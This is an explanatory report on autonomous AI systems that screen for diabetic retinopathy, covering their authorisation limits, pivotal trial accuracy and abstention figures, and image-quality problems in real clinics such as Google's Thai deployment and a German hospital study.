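# Autonomous medical screening systems in real clinics, and the limits that keep them safe

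## What an autonomous screening system does

An autonomous screening system is software that issues a screening result from a medical image without a clinician reading that image first. So far it has mainly been used to screen for diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina. The disease can lead to blindness, but doctors can treat it if they find it early. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the first such system in April 2018. Fortune (2024) described it as the first fully autonomous AI system in any field of medicine. By July 2026 the FDA had authorised four.

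### The disease and the missed examinations

About 589 million adults, or one in nine, had diabetes in 2024, and roughly 30% of people with diabetes have retinopathy, according to a 2026 review in *Retinal Physician*, a journal for eye specialists. Early retinopathy usually has no symptoms. Blurred vision, spots and sudden loss of sight come later, according to *Increasing Patient Access with LumienticsCore*, a page by Digital Diagnostics, the maker of that first system. Because someone who feels fine may already need treatment, health authorities recommend regular eye examinations for everyone with diabetes.

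England's national retinopathy screening programme began in 2003, and by 2017–18 it was screening 2.2 million people a year, 82.7% of those invited. By 2009–10, retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certifiable blindness among England's working-age adults, for the first time in at least five decades. The timing is consistent with screening having helped, but diabetes treatment also improved over those years, and the two effects cannot be separated using the blindness records.

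The United States has no such programme, and estimates of how many people miss their examinations vary. The same review reports that more than a third of US adults with diabetes do not keep to the recommended schedule. In 2018 *Retinal Physician* quoted Malvina Eydelman, who headed the FDA's division for ophthalmic devices, as saying that about half do not see their eye doctor each year. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) puts the share who miss the yearly examination above 50% even in rich countries.

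Clinics could already spare patients a separate trip to a specialist by photographing the retina at the diabetes check-up and sending the pictures to a human reader elsewhere. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells an autonomous system, point out that the reading can take days or weeks, and that many pictures are found to be unusable long after the patient has gone home. An autonomous system produces a result while the patient is still at the clinic.

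### One visit

A 58-year-old man with type 2 diabetes comes to his family doctor for a routine check, having not seen an eye specialist in three years. Before anyone takes a photograph, the staff must check that the system may screen him. Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* lists the conditions for LumineticsCore, the current name of the system that the FDA authorised in 2018. He must be at least 22 and have a diabetes diagnosis, with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. Blurred vision, floaters or sight loss that glasses cannot correct would rule him out, as would past laser treatment, injections or surgery on the retina. Pregnant patients are also excluded. A patient with symptoms should go straight to an eye specialist.

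A nurse or medical assistant then seats him at a fundus camera, which photographs the back of the eye through the pupil. LumineticsCore needs two pictures of each eye, one centred on the macula (the part of the retina that gives sharp central vision) and one on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The pictures go over the internet to a server, where software first checks whether they are good enough to analyse. If they are not, the operator gets feedback on what went wrong and tries again, according to the FDA's 2018 summary. A copy of the summary is on the *IDx-DR* page of Innolitics, a firm that republishes FDA device records.

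Retakes have a limit. In the trials of AEYE-DS, a rival system that needs only one picture per eye, Dvey-Aharon and colleagues allowed three attempts, and three more after eye drops to widen the pupil. If all six failed, the software gave no disease result.

If this patient's pictures pass, the result arrives in under a minute, according to Digital Diagnostics' *LumineticsCore®*. If the software detects more-than-mild retinopathy in at least one eye, the clinic refers him to an eye specialist. If it does not, he comes back for another test in 12 months. More-than-mild retinopathy is the level at which US systems tell the clinic to refer. It means grade 35 or higher on the standard research scale for the disease (the ETDRS scale), or swelling of the central retina.

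The doctor can discuss the result with the patient during the same visit. Duke University's endocrinology clinics planned their programme around results in about 30 seconds, and staff there start the referral to ophthalmology immediately, according to Duke Eye Center's *Duke Launches First Large-Scale AI-Powered Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program*. Some clinics also automate the referral step. AEYE-DS now connects to Epic, a widely used electronic medical records system, and Retinal Physician reports that the link alerts ophthalmology whenever the software finds signs of disease.

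If his pictures had failed, the LumineticsCore label would have required an immediate retest or a referral. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) describes how Johns Hopkins Medicine's primary care clinics refer patients after either a positive or a non-diagnostic result.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Any accuracy figure depends on the reference standard, which is the examination or expert grading against which testers compare the software. LumineticsCore was still called IDx-DR during its pivotal trial, the study on which a regulator bases its decision. For that trial, professional photographers took wider-field pictures through dilated pupils and added a cross-sectional scan of the macula. Three experienced readers graded the images without seeing the software's result, and the trial counted a patient as having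 more-than-mild retinopathy if at least two of them saw it.

In an invented but plausible example, 20 of 200 patients with readable pictures have more-than-mild retinopathy by the reference standard.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags | 17 | 18 | 35 |
| System clears | 3 | 162 | 165 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, here 17 of 20, or 85%. (In the IDx-DR trial it was 173 of 198, or 87.4%.) Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the system clears, here 162 of 180, or 90%. Each is calculated within one column of the table, among people whose disease status is already known.

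A clinic starts with a patient's result and needs the rows of the table to judge how likely that result is to be correct. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the disease, here 17 of 35, or about 49%. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who do not have it, here 162 of 165, or about 98%. About half of the alarms are false, even though the system correctly clears 90% of healthy patients, because healthy patients greatly outnumber sick ones.

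Predictive values therefore shift with how common the disease is. If 60 of the 200 patients are ill and sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the system flags 51 ill people and 14 healthy ones, and the positive predictive value rises to 78%. It also misses nine people instead of three, and the negative predictive value falls to 93%. Trials show the same pattern. AEYE-DS had a positive predictive value of 60% in a study where 12.3% of participants had the disease. iPredict-DR, the newest of the US systems, had a lower sensitivity but a positive predictive value of 77%, according to the FDA summary that Innolitics reproduces. Its published figures imply that about a quarter of participants were ill. A buyer who compared the two systems on positive predictive value alone would mostly be comparing how common the disease was in each study.

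The table leaves out people for whom the system abstained, meaning it refused to give a disease result. This usually happens because the image is ungradable, or too poor for the system or a human grader to give a result. Software and human graders do not always fail on the same patients. Suppose 210 people came to the clinic and the software abstained on ten, four of whom had the disease. The system has flagged 17 of the 24 ill people, or 71%, and the 85% describes only those with readable images. If the clinic refers all ten, 21 of the 24 go on to a specialist, but if it sends them home, seven ill people leave without a referral.

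### Who looks again

The 35 flagged patients in the table are referred to an eye specialist, who examines them and finds that 18 do not have the disease. These false alarms take time and cause worry, but the specialist corrects them if the patients attend. Referral completion, the share of referred patients who attend, has often been low. The 165 cleared patients have no further check until the following year. Clearing them is a rule-out, a decision that a patient needs no further examination now, and nobody at the clinic has the training to notice the three mistakes among them. Hanhart, Celi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, estimate that people with negative results, whom the retina specialist never meets, may make up 85–90% of a screened population.

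Patients with a negative result are tested again after a year, which gives another chance to catch slowly progressing disease that the first test missed. Under the label, clinics should also advise patients to report any change in vision at once. But early retinopathy rarely changes vision, and the yearly test depends on the return of people who have often missed appointments before. A negative result also doesn't rule out other eye diseases. LumineticsCore does not test for glaucoma, for which people with diabetes may be at higher risk, and its label includes a recommendation for a separate glaucoma examination.

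### Autonomous systems and assisting systems

Much of the AI in eye care assists a clinician. The software marks or grades an image, and the clinician looks at the same image and decides. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 21 clinicians graded retinal images with and without such help. With it, the accuracy of the primary care doctors on colour photographs rose from 79.9% to 85.7%. The experiment measured the clinician and the software together. When an autonomous system grades an image, no clinician checks the result, so the software's errors become the clinic's errors.

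Some screening arrangements combine software with human readers. In a Thai national screening study, software issued referrals on the spot for 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites, while retina specialists checked the images it had already read. UK researchers have tested a different division of work, in which software reads first and human graders review every image it flags and a sample of those it clears.

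The same software can work with or without human graders. EyeArt, the second system that the FDA authorised, reads images alone in US clinics, but researchers evaluated it as a first filter ahead of human graders on 30,000 people in the English programme. Autonomy therefore depends more on what regulators permit and how clinics use the software than on the algorithm. In an autonomous system, no person reads the image before the result arrives, but people still choose the patients, take the photographs and pass on the result. Under the LumineticsCore label, physicians should also review that result and advise the patient.

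### The systems in use

Digital Diagnostics, a company in Iowa, makes LumineticsCore. The system's US authorisation covers use with one desktop camera, the Topcon NW400. Hanhart and colleagues cite the company's own figure that the system has reached more than 1,000 clinics.

EyeArt, made by Eyenuk in California, received its first US clearance in August 2020. It reports vision-threatening retinopathy separately from more-than-mild retinopathy and can screen adults already diagnosed with mild disease, as the American Academy of Ophthalmology noted at the time. A further clearance in 2023 allowed its use with more cameras. By then, according to the trade magazine Insight, it had screened more than 230,000 patients worldwide and had an EU approval that also covers age-related macular degeneration and glaucomatous damage to the optic nerve. EyeArt is also permitted in Canada, where a clinic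 in Thunder Bay, Ontario, screened 202 adults with it (AJMC, 2026).

AEYE-DS, from AEYE Health, received US clearance in 2022 and again in 2024. The 2024 clearance made it the first autonomous system that the FDA cleared for use with a handheld camera, according to Retinal Physician. The FDA cleared iPredict-DR, from iHealthScreen in New York, on 2 July 2026, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record.

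The Thai study used Google's ARDA (Automated Retinal Disease Assessment) software. ARDA has no US authorisation. Innolitics' *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device* lists all eight FDA decisions in this class of device up to July 2026, and none is for a Google system. Fortune reported in March 2024 that Google had clearance in some other countries.

Dvey-Aharon and colleagues write that the first two autonomous systems account for less than 0.1% of US retinopathy screenings, several years after authorisation. The group has a rival product to sell, but Ophthalmology Times describes a cohort study of billing codes that also found minimal use. Such a small share is compatible with use in a thousand clinics if most of those clinics screen very few people.

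### Bounded autonomy

Each US authorisation specifies the device's intended use, which covers the patients, cameras, users and outputs. This makes the devices a working example of bounded autonomy, in which a system may act alone only on stated inputs, for stated patients and with stated outputs, and everything else is passed to a person. For LumineticsCore, the inputs are good-quality colour photographs from one model of camera, and the patients are adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The disease result is either detected or not detected. Patients who have floaters, or whose pictures stay blurred after the drops, fall outside these limits and go to an eye specialist.

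The software enforces only part of this boundary. It can measure the quality of a photograph and withhold a result. Staff have to ask about pregnancy, past laser treatment or blurred vision, and the label makes the user responsible for matching each picture to the right patient. If a clinic skips the questions, it can receive a definite result for someone the system is not authorised to screen.

Different parties are responsible for different limits. Regulators and makers decide which patients the system may screen and what results it may give. The software can decline to give a result, but this protects the patient only if the clinic acts on it. Human checks, such as having readers review a sample of cleared images, are the main way to find missed cases, and someone has to pay the readers. Liability determines who pays for a missed case. The maker of LumineticsCore accepts liability by contract,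 while most sellers of medical AI leave it with the physician.

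## What the authorisation trials proved

Regulators use pivotal trials to set the limits on these systems, and clinics that buy them rely on the same evidence. The headline accuracy figures come from particular patients photographed under particular conditions, and they leave out some participants. The trial of IDx-DR (now LumineticsCore) is unusually well documented, so it is a good one to examine closely.

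### How the IDx-DR trial worked

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that ten US primary care practices enrolled 900 people with diabetes between January and July 2017. The trial was open to adults with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy and no visual symptoms, much the same conditions as on the system's label today.

A trial needs enough people with the disease to measure sensitivity, and the plan called for 149. Partway through, the trial's statistician, who could not see any results, switched recruitment towards people with poorly controlled blood sugar, who are more likely to have retinopathy. This practice, called enrichment, supplied 319 of the 819 people in the final analysis. Of those 319, 101 (32%) had more-than-mild retinopathy, compared with 97 (19%) of the other 500. Enrichment also raised the positive predictive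 value, which the FDA summary on Innolitics gives as 73%. At a disease rate of 19%, it would be about 69%.

Existing clinic staff who had never imaged an eye before took the photographs. Each attended one four-hour course on taking pictures, improving poor ones and sending them to the software, documented that they had successfully photographed ten people, and had no further training. For each patient, they could make three attempts before dilating the pupils with eye drops and three more afterwards. Among patients who got a result, 64.7% needed only one attempt, 11.7% needed one or two retakes without drops, and 23.6% needed drops. Most of those who needed drops got a result on the first attempt after dilation.

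Every participant then had professional photographs and a macular scan as the reference standard. The photographs covered more than twice the area of retina that the software analysed. The Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which has long graded images for major diabetes trials, decided who had the disease. Because people the software cleared were also examined this way, researchers could count the cases it missed, which a working clinic can rarely do.

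IDx, which made the software, paid for the trial. To limit its influence, a contract research organisation managed the data, and another outside firm locked the software before recruitment began and kept IDx from seeing the results until the data were final. The graders, clinic staff and statisticians did not see the software's disease results.

### The results and the pass mark

The software flagged 173 of the 198 people with more-than-mild retinopathy (87.4% sensitivity) and cleared 556 of the 621 without it (89.5% specificity). The published headline figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, come from a statistical model that also corrects the specificity for enrichment.

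Abràmoff and colleagues write that the system exceeded its pre-set endpoints of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. This is true of the estimates, but the formal test of success was whether the trial could rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, ran from 81.8% to 91.2%. The trial is therefore strong evidence that sensitivity was above 75%, but weak evidence that it was above 85%. The specificity result was more secure, because its interval started at 88.3%, above the 82.5% endpoint.

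The 25 missed patients mostly had milder disease. The software flagged everyone at level 43 or higher on the ETDRS scale, including all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the advanced stage in which fragile new blood vessels grow. The missed patients were therefore at level 35, the lowest grade that calls for referral, or had swelling near the centre of the retina. A year's delay probably harms a level-35 patient less than it would harm someone with new vessels. Still, 16 people is a small sample, and the result is also compatible with a true detection rate of about 80%.

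Macular swelling was a harder test, because flat photographs don't show thickness. The scans found swelling at the very centre of the macula in 19 people. The software flagged 16 of them, although the reading centre's graders had identified the swelling from photographs in only six. (The software may have flagged some of these people for other signs of retinopathy.)

### The people without a result

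Of the 900 participants, eight did not complete the procedures and another 40 had no complete grade from the reading centre. The software gave no disease result for 33 of the remaining 852 after all permitted attempts, so the reported rate of usable results was 96.1% (819 of 852).

Abràmoff and colleagues also calculated a worst case by assuming that the software was wrong about all 40 people without a reference grade, which lowered sensitivity to 80.7%. This leaves out the 33 people for whom the software gave no result, who need a separate calculation. Ten of them had more-than-mild retinopathy, and what happened to them would depend on the clinic.

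| What the clinic does with the 33 refused patients | Sick people referred | Healthy people not referred |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out of the count | 173/198 (87.4%) | 556/621 (89.5%) |
| Sends them home | 173/208 (83.2%) | 579/644 (89.9%) |
| Refers them all | 183/208 (88.0%) | 556/644 (86.3%) |

The same software therefore finds 83% or 88% of sick patients, depending on what staff do after a refusal. Referring all 33 patients raises referrals from 238 to 271 and catches ten more people with the disease. Those ten cases justify the 23 unnecessary appointments, provided the eye clinic has room and the patients attend. Referring them all is also close to what the label requires.

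Some passages of the FDA summary give 38 refusals and 35 missing grades, while the paper gives 33 and 40. With 38 refusals, ten of them in people with the disease, the two sensitivities stay the same and specificity under universal referral drops slightly to 85.7%.

The 73 people outside the final analysis also differed from the rest. Nearly half (48%) had a cloudy lens, or one that the graders could not assess, compared with 10% of those in the analysis. 47% were Black, compared with 28%. The paper reports no significant difference by race, but a simple comparison of the two shares suggests that a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in a thousand. The published breakdown combines refusals with missing reference grades, so it cannot show which of the two caused the gap. A clinic with many older patients or many Black patients has reason to count its own refusals by group.

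### How EyeArt and AEYE-DS compare

The trials of the other two established US systems followed the same basic plan, using newly taken photographs, a locked threshold for disease and an outside reading centre. Their details differ enough to make direct comparison risky.

| | IDx-DR | EyeArt | AEYE-DS, desktop camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 900 enrolled, 819 analysed | 942 consented, 893 completed | 531 enrolled, 462 analysed |
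| Sites | 10 primary care | 15 primary care and eye care | 8 hospitals, primary care clinics and research centres |
| Enriched recruitment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unit of accuracy | Person | Eye | Person |
| Pictures per eye | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 87.2% (81.8–91.2) | 95.5% (92.4–98.5) | 93.0% (83.3–97.2) |
| Specificity (95% interval) | 90.7% (88.3–92.7) | 85.0% (82.6–87.4) | 91.4% (88.2–93.7) |
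| Usable result, with drops if needed | 96.1% | 97.4% | 99.1% |

The EyeArt figures come from *Pivotal Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System* (2021), and the accuracy figures in the table are for undilated eyes. The software could grade 87.4% of eyes without dilating drops. Specificity was measured per eye and would be lower per person, because a patient with two healthy eyes has two chances of a false alarm. If errors in the two eyes were unrelated, a specificity of 85% per eye would become 72% per person. The errors are probably related, so the per-person figure should lie between the two. Sensitivity would be higher per person when both eyes have disease, because the software has two chances to detect it.

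The FDA's main analysis covered 655 of the 893 people, according to the agency's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *EyeArt*. The exclusions included 122 people enrolled at retina clinics and 96 with a recorded history of retinopathy. Only 45 of the 655 were primary care patients enrolled in order of arrival, before enrichment, which let sites favour people at higher risk. These 45 are the closest match to ordinary screening, but they had only 11 diseased eyes. EyeArt flagged all 11, and the confidence interval for its sensitivity starts at 74%. Among the 335 primary care patients enrolled during enrichment, it flagged 92 of 99 diseased eyes.

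Adding up the summary's counts for all groups allows the same calculation for EyeArt as for IDx-DR of how eyes without a result affect accuracy. After dilation where needed, EyeArt gave no result for 35 eyes that the reading centre could grade, and ten of them (29%) had more-than-mild retinopathy, compared with 15% of all the eyes that the reading centre graded. Sensitivity is 94.4% if these 35 eyes are left out, 89.4% if none of them are referred and 94.7% if all of them are. Referring them all gives a specificity of 84.4%. In IDx-DR's trial, too, disease was somewhat more common among eyes without a result than among the rest, although the numbers were too small to be sure. Clinics should not assume that eyes the software cannot grade have only an average risk of disease.

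AEYE-DS had the simplest recruitment, because its desktop-camera study enrolled people as they came. Of those analysed, 12.3% had the disease, about half the share in the IDx-DR trial. That makes the study a better guide to how many false alarms a typical clinic will see, but it measured sensitivity on only 57 people with the disease. The software flagged 53 of them. It cleared 370 of the 405 people without the disease, according to the FDA summary in Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*. The 99.1% rate of usable results implies that the software failed to give a result for only about four people, so most of the 69 enrolled people missing from the accuracy figures were left out for other reasons. Even if all four had the disease and went without referral, sensitivity would still be 53 of 61, or 87%.

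The FDA summary also reports a result missing from the published paper by Dvey-Aharon and colleagues. The company tested its software with two pictures per eye as well as one. With two, sensitivity rose to 94.7%, but specificity fell to 88.6%, and the lower end of the specificity interval, 85.2%, was below the pre-set goal of 87%. The FDA still allowed both methods. More false alarms are acceptable for a small gain in sensitivity if specialists can see the extra patients, but a buyer who read only the paper would not know there was a choice.

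Dvey-Aharon and colleagues report three studies in over 1,200 patients. The number of separate people is closer to 900, because the second study re-photographed 317 people from the first with a handheld camera. The two handheld studies found sensitivities of 92% and 93%, with intervals starting at 79% and 80%. Neither would have met the desktop study's sensitivity requirement, which was that the lower end of the interval be above 82%. The handheld results are consistent with good performance, but both samples were small.

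AEYE-DS had higher estimated sensitivity and specificity than IDx-DR, and the same paper presents it as more accurate. But the confidence intervals overlap widely on both measures, so the difference could be chance, and the trials tested different people. EyeArt's higher sensitivity came with more false alarms, as usually happens when a maker sets a lower threshold for flagging disease. Ranking the three would require testing them on the same patients and counting refusals in the same way.

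### What the trials supplied that a clinic may lack

The IDx-DR trial got results for 96% of its 852 graded patients by retaking images and dilating pupils when needed. The first attempt alone would have given results for about 62%, and two retakes would have raised that to about 73%. The rest required dilating drops and three more attempts. Dilation could take up to 30 minutes, and IDx provided the drops. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues argue that primary care clinics cannot realistically dilate pupils because of the liability risk. Ten primary care sites did so in this trial, but a clinic that chooses not to should not expect to reach 96%. In a Liberian clinic, *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* found that 11.7% of participants had no gradable eye.

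The operators were beginners, which makes the trials more realistic than studies with professional photographers. But they had just finished a standard course, on equipment the maker had installed. Clinics have staff turnover, and a nurse who learned from a colleague six months ago may take worse pictures. The operator can affect the result even when the software accepts the image. In a separate EyeArt study of 62 eyes, each photographed by three operators, all three sets of pictures led to the same result for about 90% of the eyes. IDx-DR was more consistent in its own small test, giving 23 of 24 people the same disease result across repeated sessions.

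Each trial also used a fixed choice of camera, and accuracy measured on one camera doesn't automatically carry over to another. When Eyenuk wanted to add a Topcon camera to its authorisation, it photographed the same group of patients with the new model and the older Canon ones. According to the FDA (2023), specificity was 91.1% with the Topcon and 86.4% with the Canons. The confidence intervals overlap, but in that sample the Topcon gave 22 false alarms and the Canons 34, out of about 250 healthy eyes.

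The patients were also a selected group. They had no visual symptoms, agreed to take part and sat through two rounds of photography. In the IDx-DR trial, 892 of the 900 participants finished everything. People who have skipped eye examinations for years may be harder to photograph and may have more advanced disease. The trials also differed in their mix of patients, with type 1 diabetes in 23% of EyeArt's participants and 7% of IDx-DR's.

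### Why the trials still count

Despite these conditions, the pivotal trials are much better evidence than a test on stored images. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had reached a sensitivity of 97% in the laboratory, ten points higher than in its trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference partly to less practised photographers in the trial and partly to its stricter reference standard, since the laboratory graders had seen only the same flat images as the software. They also attribute it to the trial's design, which enrolled patients before testing them instead of choosing images from an archive. The lower figure is more useful to a clinic because it reflects problems that the clinic will have.

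The strict standard also matters when comparing software with doctors. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the retina directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading scale. *Artificial intelligence-driven transformations in diabetes care*, a literature review, describes a comparison using 521 people from the EyeArt trial. The software had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 88%, while the ophthalmologists had a sensitivity of 27% and a specificity of 99%. Some of the doctors' misses may have been small lesions that graders find only by studying wide-field photographs closely, so 27% shouldn't be read as the share of dangerous disease that doctors catch. But the review also reports that some ophthalmologists missed vision-threatening cases and that EyeArt missed none. A system that misses one referable patient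 in eight falls well short of a perfect examination, but it still looks good compared with the one many patients would have had.

The trials measured a single examination of each patient. In the IDx-DR trial, clinic staff never saw the disease results, so the study could not test whether doctors would explain a positive result properly or whether patients would go to a specialist. The trial had no comparison group receiving usual care and did not follow patients' sight, so it can't show that autonomous screening prevents blindness, although early treatment does. It also can't show how many of the 25 missed patients the next yearly test would have caught.

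The software has also changed since the trials. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* records that the evidence for a later version was a re-analysis of data from 850 people in the original trial. This kind of re-analysis can show that new software reads the old photographs as well as its predecessor did, but it can't test the software on new photographs taken by today's staff. Eyenuk re-ran version 2.2.0 of EyeArt on data from the 655 people in its pivotal trial and also measured its accuracy on new photographs of 171 others.

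## Getting a usable image in an ordinary clinic

The three established US systems gave usable results for 96% to 99% of the people or eyes in their pivotal trials. Clinics outside those trials have reported rates from about 55% to more than 99%. Most of that variation comes from the photography, before the software grades the images.

### Why photographs fail

A fundus camera lights and photographs the retina through the pupil. In a dark room the pupil widens by itself, but if daylight leaks round a blind, it narrows and the picture comes out dark or shadowed. Stray light can also enter the camera and leave a haze at the edge of the picture. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Tran, Estevez and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 studies and found three in which uneven or stray light caused trouble. One study used a light-tight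 cloth to keep stray light out. Even with a trained technician taking every photograph in a dark room, only 69% of 1,432 photographs at a hospital clinic in Taiwan were good enough to analyse.

Pupils get smaller with age, and the camera's flash makes them smaller still, so the later pictures in a set are harder to take than the first. Dilating drops solve much of this problem. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, doctors used a handheld camera to photograph 700 people with diabetes. Before drops, 31.0% had at least one eye that a grader could not read, and afterwards 11.4% did. The share with both eyes unreadable fell from 12.0% to 1.1%. Drops do not clear a cataract, which scatters light on its way into the eye and again on its way out. Cataracts also become more common with age.

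Cameras vary widely, even within one country. *Influence of Different Types of Retinal Cameras* lists seven models in Thailand's national screening programme, with resolutions from 2 to 18 megapixels. Handheld cameras are easier to move but harder to keep still. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* cites a drop of about 20% in gradable images when staff use handheld cameras on undilated pupils.

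Some failures come from the software's image requirements. IDx-DR needs two pictures of each eye, so a patient with only one eye cannot get a result. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, IDx-DR could not analyze 7.8% of patients because pictures were missing. The figure was 5.7% for RetCAD, a rival program that accepts one to eight pictures per eye and can read a single eye.

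The operator has to line up the camera with the pupil, focus it, keep the eyelid out of the way and notice a bad picture before sending it. EyeArt's servers analyze a patient's pictures within 60 seconds, according to *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, but the patient also has to wait for the upload.

### Google's system in 11 Thai clinics

The best-known account of these problems comes from Thailand, where nurses photographed patients' eyes at diabetes check-ups and sent the pictures to specialists elsewhere, and an answer could take ten weeks. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retina specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Google's software could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

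*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes what happened when nurses used the system. Over eight months, the researchers regularly visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai and watched nurses screen patients. They interviewed the nurses about what they expected of the software and, later, how it had worked out. A separate study of the software's performance ran alongside, with patients who had agreed to take part. The field study therefore focused on work in the clinic and reports few findings on accuracy.

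The software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to refuse anything below a quality threshold, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. A picture with a blur or a dark patch in one corner might still look readable to a nurse. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that the software may refuse such a picture because the blemish could hide part of the retina that it needs for a definite result. Refusing these pictures is defensible for a system working alone.

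Nurses responded by retaking pictures, and sometimes by editing a rejected one to get it through, which took time and did not always work. Editing is also a safety problem, because a brightened picture may pass the quality check without containing any more information about the retina. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because they worried about the travel, time and cost of an on-the-spot referral.

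Those worries were reasonable because, under the original protocol, a patient with an ungradable image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. That trip was hard for patients who had no car or lost a day's pay for each appointment. Nurses found it especially frustrating when they could see no sign of disease in the rejected image.

Slow internet connections made the queue longer. Some images took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. At that speed, a system that needs four pictures per patient would take four to six minutes to upload them. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten of them in the first two hours.

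The study also found that when the software worked, nurses could identify a positive result at once and refer the patient sooner. Beede said that one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, was "unstoppable" with the tool.

The published record shows that Google continued the project after the field study, although some later accounts say that it failed or that Google halted it. Datamation's *What We Learned from Google's Healthcare AI Mixed Results* called it "somewhat failed", and *AI in the "Real World"* (2020) described the system's "failures" once deployed. During the study, Google's researchers changed the protocol so that eye specialists reviewed ungradable images with the patient's records before anyone had to travel. The prospective accuracy study in the Thai national programme, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, continued screening patients until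 29 March 2020. Google later licensed the software to partners in Thailand and India, and by its own count there have been more than 600,000 screenings worldwide. In 2025 Jackie Wang, Google's country director for Thailand, announced a plan for about a million more in the country over ten years, free to patients.

### The Karlsburg study

A German study gives much more detail about which patients the camera doesn't work for. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested the software on 875 inpatients at a diabetes hospital in Karlsburg between February 2020 and November 2021. The hospital has no permanent eye doctor and offers eye assessments once a week, so autonomous screening would clearly be useful there. The patients were aged 8 to 92, with a mean age of 52, and half had type 1 diabetes. The study did not exclude anyone because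 of existing eye disease.

One of four trained operators tried to take two pictures of each eye. The protocol allowed no dilating drops, and no retakes once the software had rejected a set. Hunfeld and colleagues wanted to imitate a busy practice without an eye doctor, where drops carry a small risk of setting off acute glaucoma. They cite a Dutch study in which this happened to two of 6,760 people. Two days later, an ophthalmologist dilated each patient's pupils and examined the retina to provide the reference standard.

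| | Patients | Mean age | Mean pupil width* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software gave a result | 555 (63.4%) | 46.4 | 4.28 mm |
| Software rejected the pictures | 228 (26.1%) | 61.0 | 3.49 mm |
| Operator could not get the pictures | 92 (10.5%) | 63.9 | 2.65 mm |

*Measured in 141 patients, using the narrower pupil.

More than a third of the patients therefore got no result. Among those with a pupil under 3 mm, only 32% got one. Very small pupils tended to prevent any picture, while slightly larger ones tended to allow a picture that the software then rejected. The software rejected the pictures of 52% of the 29 patients whose right pupil measured between 3.0 and 3.7 mm, and of about 60% of the patients with a cataract that obscured the view, although there were only about 20 of the latter.

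Most of the software's rejections appear justified. Ophthalmologists later graded the same pictures, and the published percentages imply that they could read only about 40 of the 228 sets that the software had rejected.

#### Sicker eyes failed more often

Imaging failed most often in the patients who most needed an examination. Operators did not get a full set of pictures for 50% of the 16 patients with recorded swelling of the left macula, 37% of the 63 with severe retinopathy in the left eye, and 32% of the 68 with severe retinopathy in the right eye, although the paper marks the right-eye difference as not significant. The failure rate was 34% among patients who had already had laser treatment. People with damaged central vision may find it hard to keep their gaze on the camera's target, and many of them are also older.

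The software's sensitivity for severe retinopathy was 94.4%, but only among patients who got a result. Two people with severe disease got a milder grade, so the percentage implies that 36 such people got a result and that the software graded 34 of them correctly. At least 68 patients in the study had severe disease, so at least 32 of them, close to half, never got a result. If a clinic sent home everyone without a result, it would find no more than half of its severe cases.

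#### One operator's learning curve

Two nurses and a medical student took most of the pictures. One nurse ended with no result for 42% of 474 patients, compared with 27% of 212 for the other nurse and 29% of 86 for the student. The first nurse got no pictures from 15.8% of patients, while the student got some from every patient. Patients were not randomly assigned to operators, so the first nurse may have had harder cases.

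Hunfeld and colleagues tracked the student's results day by day. The software rejected 46.9% of the student's picture sets on the first day and none on the fourth. Covid-19 restrictions then stopped the work for 196 days, and afterwards the rejection rate was 18.8%. The time needed for a full set of pictures fell from 219 seconds on the first day to 137 before the break, and was 165 after it. These results come from one student and 86 patients, so the daily percentages rest on small numbers. Still, a skill that takes days to learn and fades over months is a problem for a clinic where a nurse uses the camera twice a week.

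#### Grades that ran too high

When the software gave a result, it often graded the disease as worse than the ophthalmologist did. In Europe, IDx-DR reports four levels (none, mild, moderate or severe). Its grade matched the examination in 54.2% of patients, was too high in 41.0% and too low in 4.8%. Specificity for severe disease was 90.5%, but the examination confirmed severe disease in only about 34 of the 82 people the software graded as severe.

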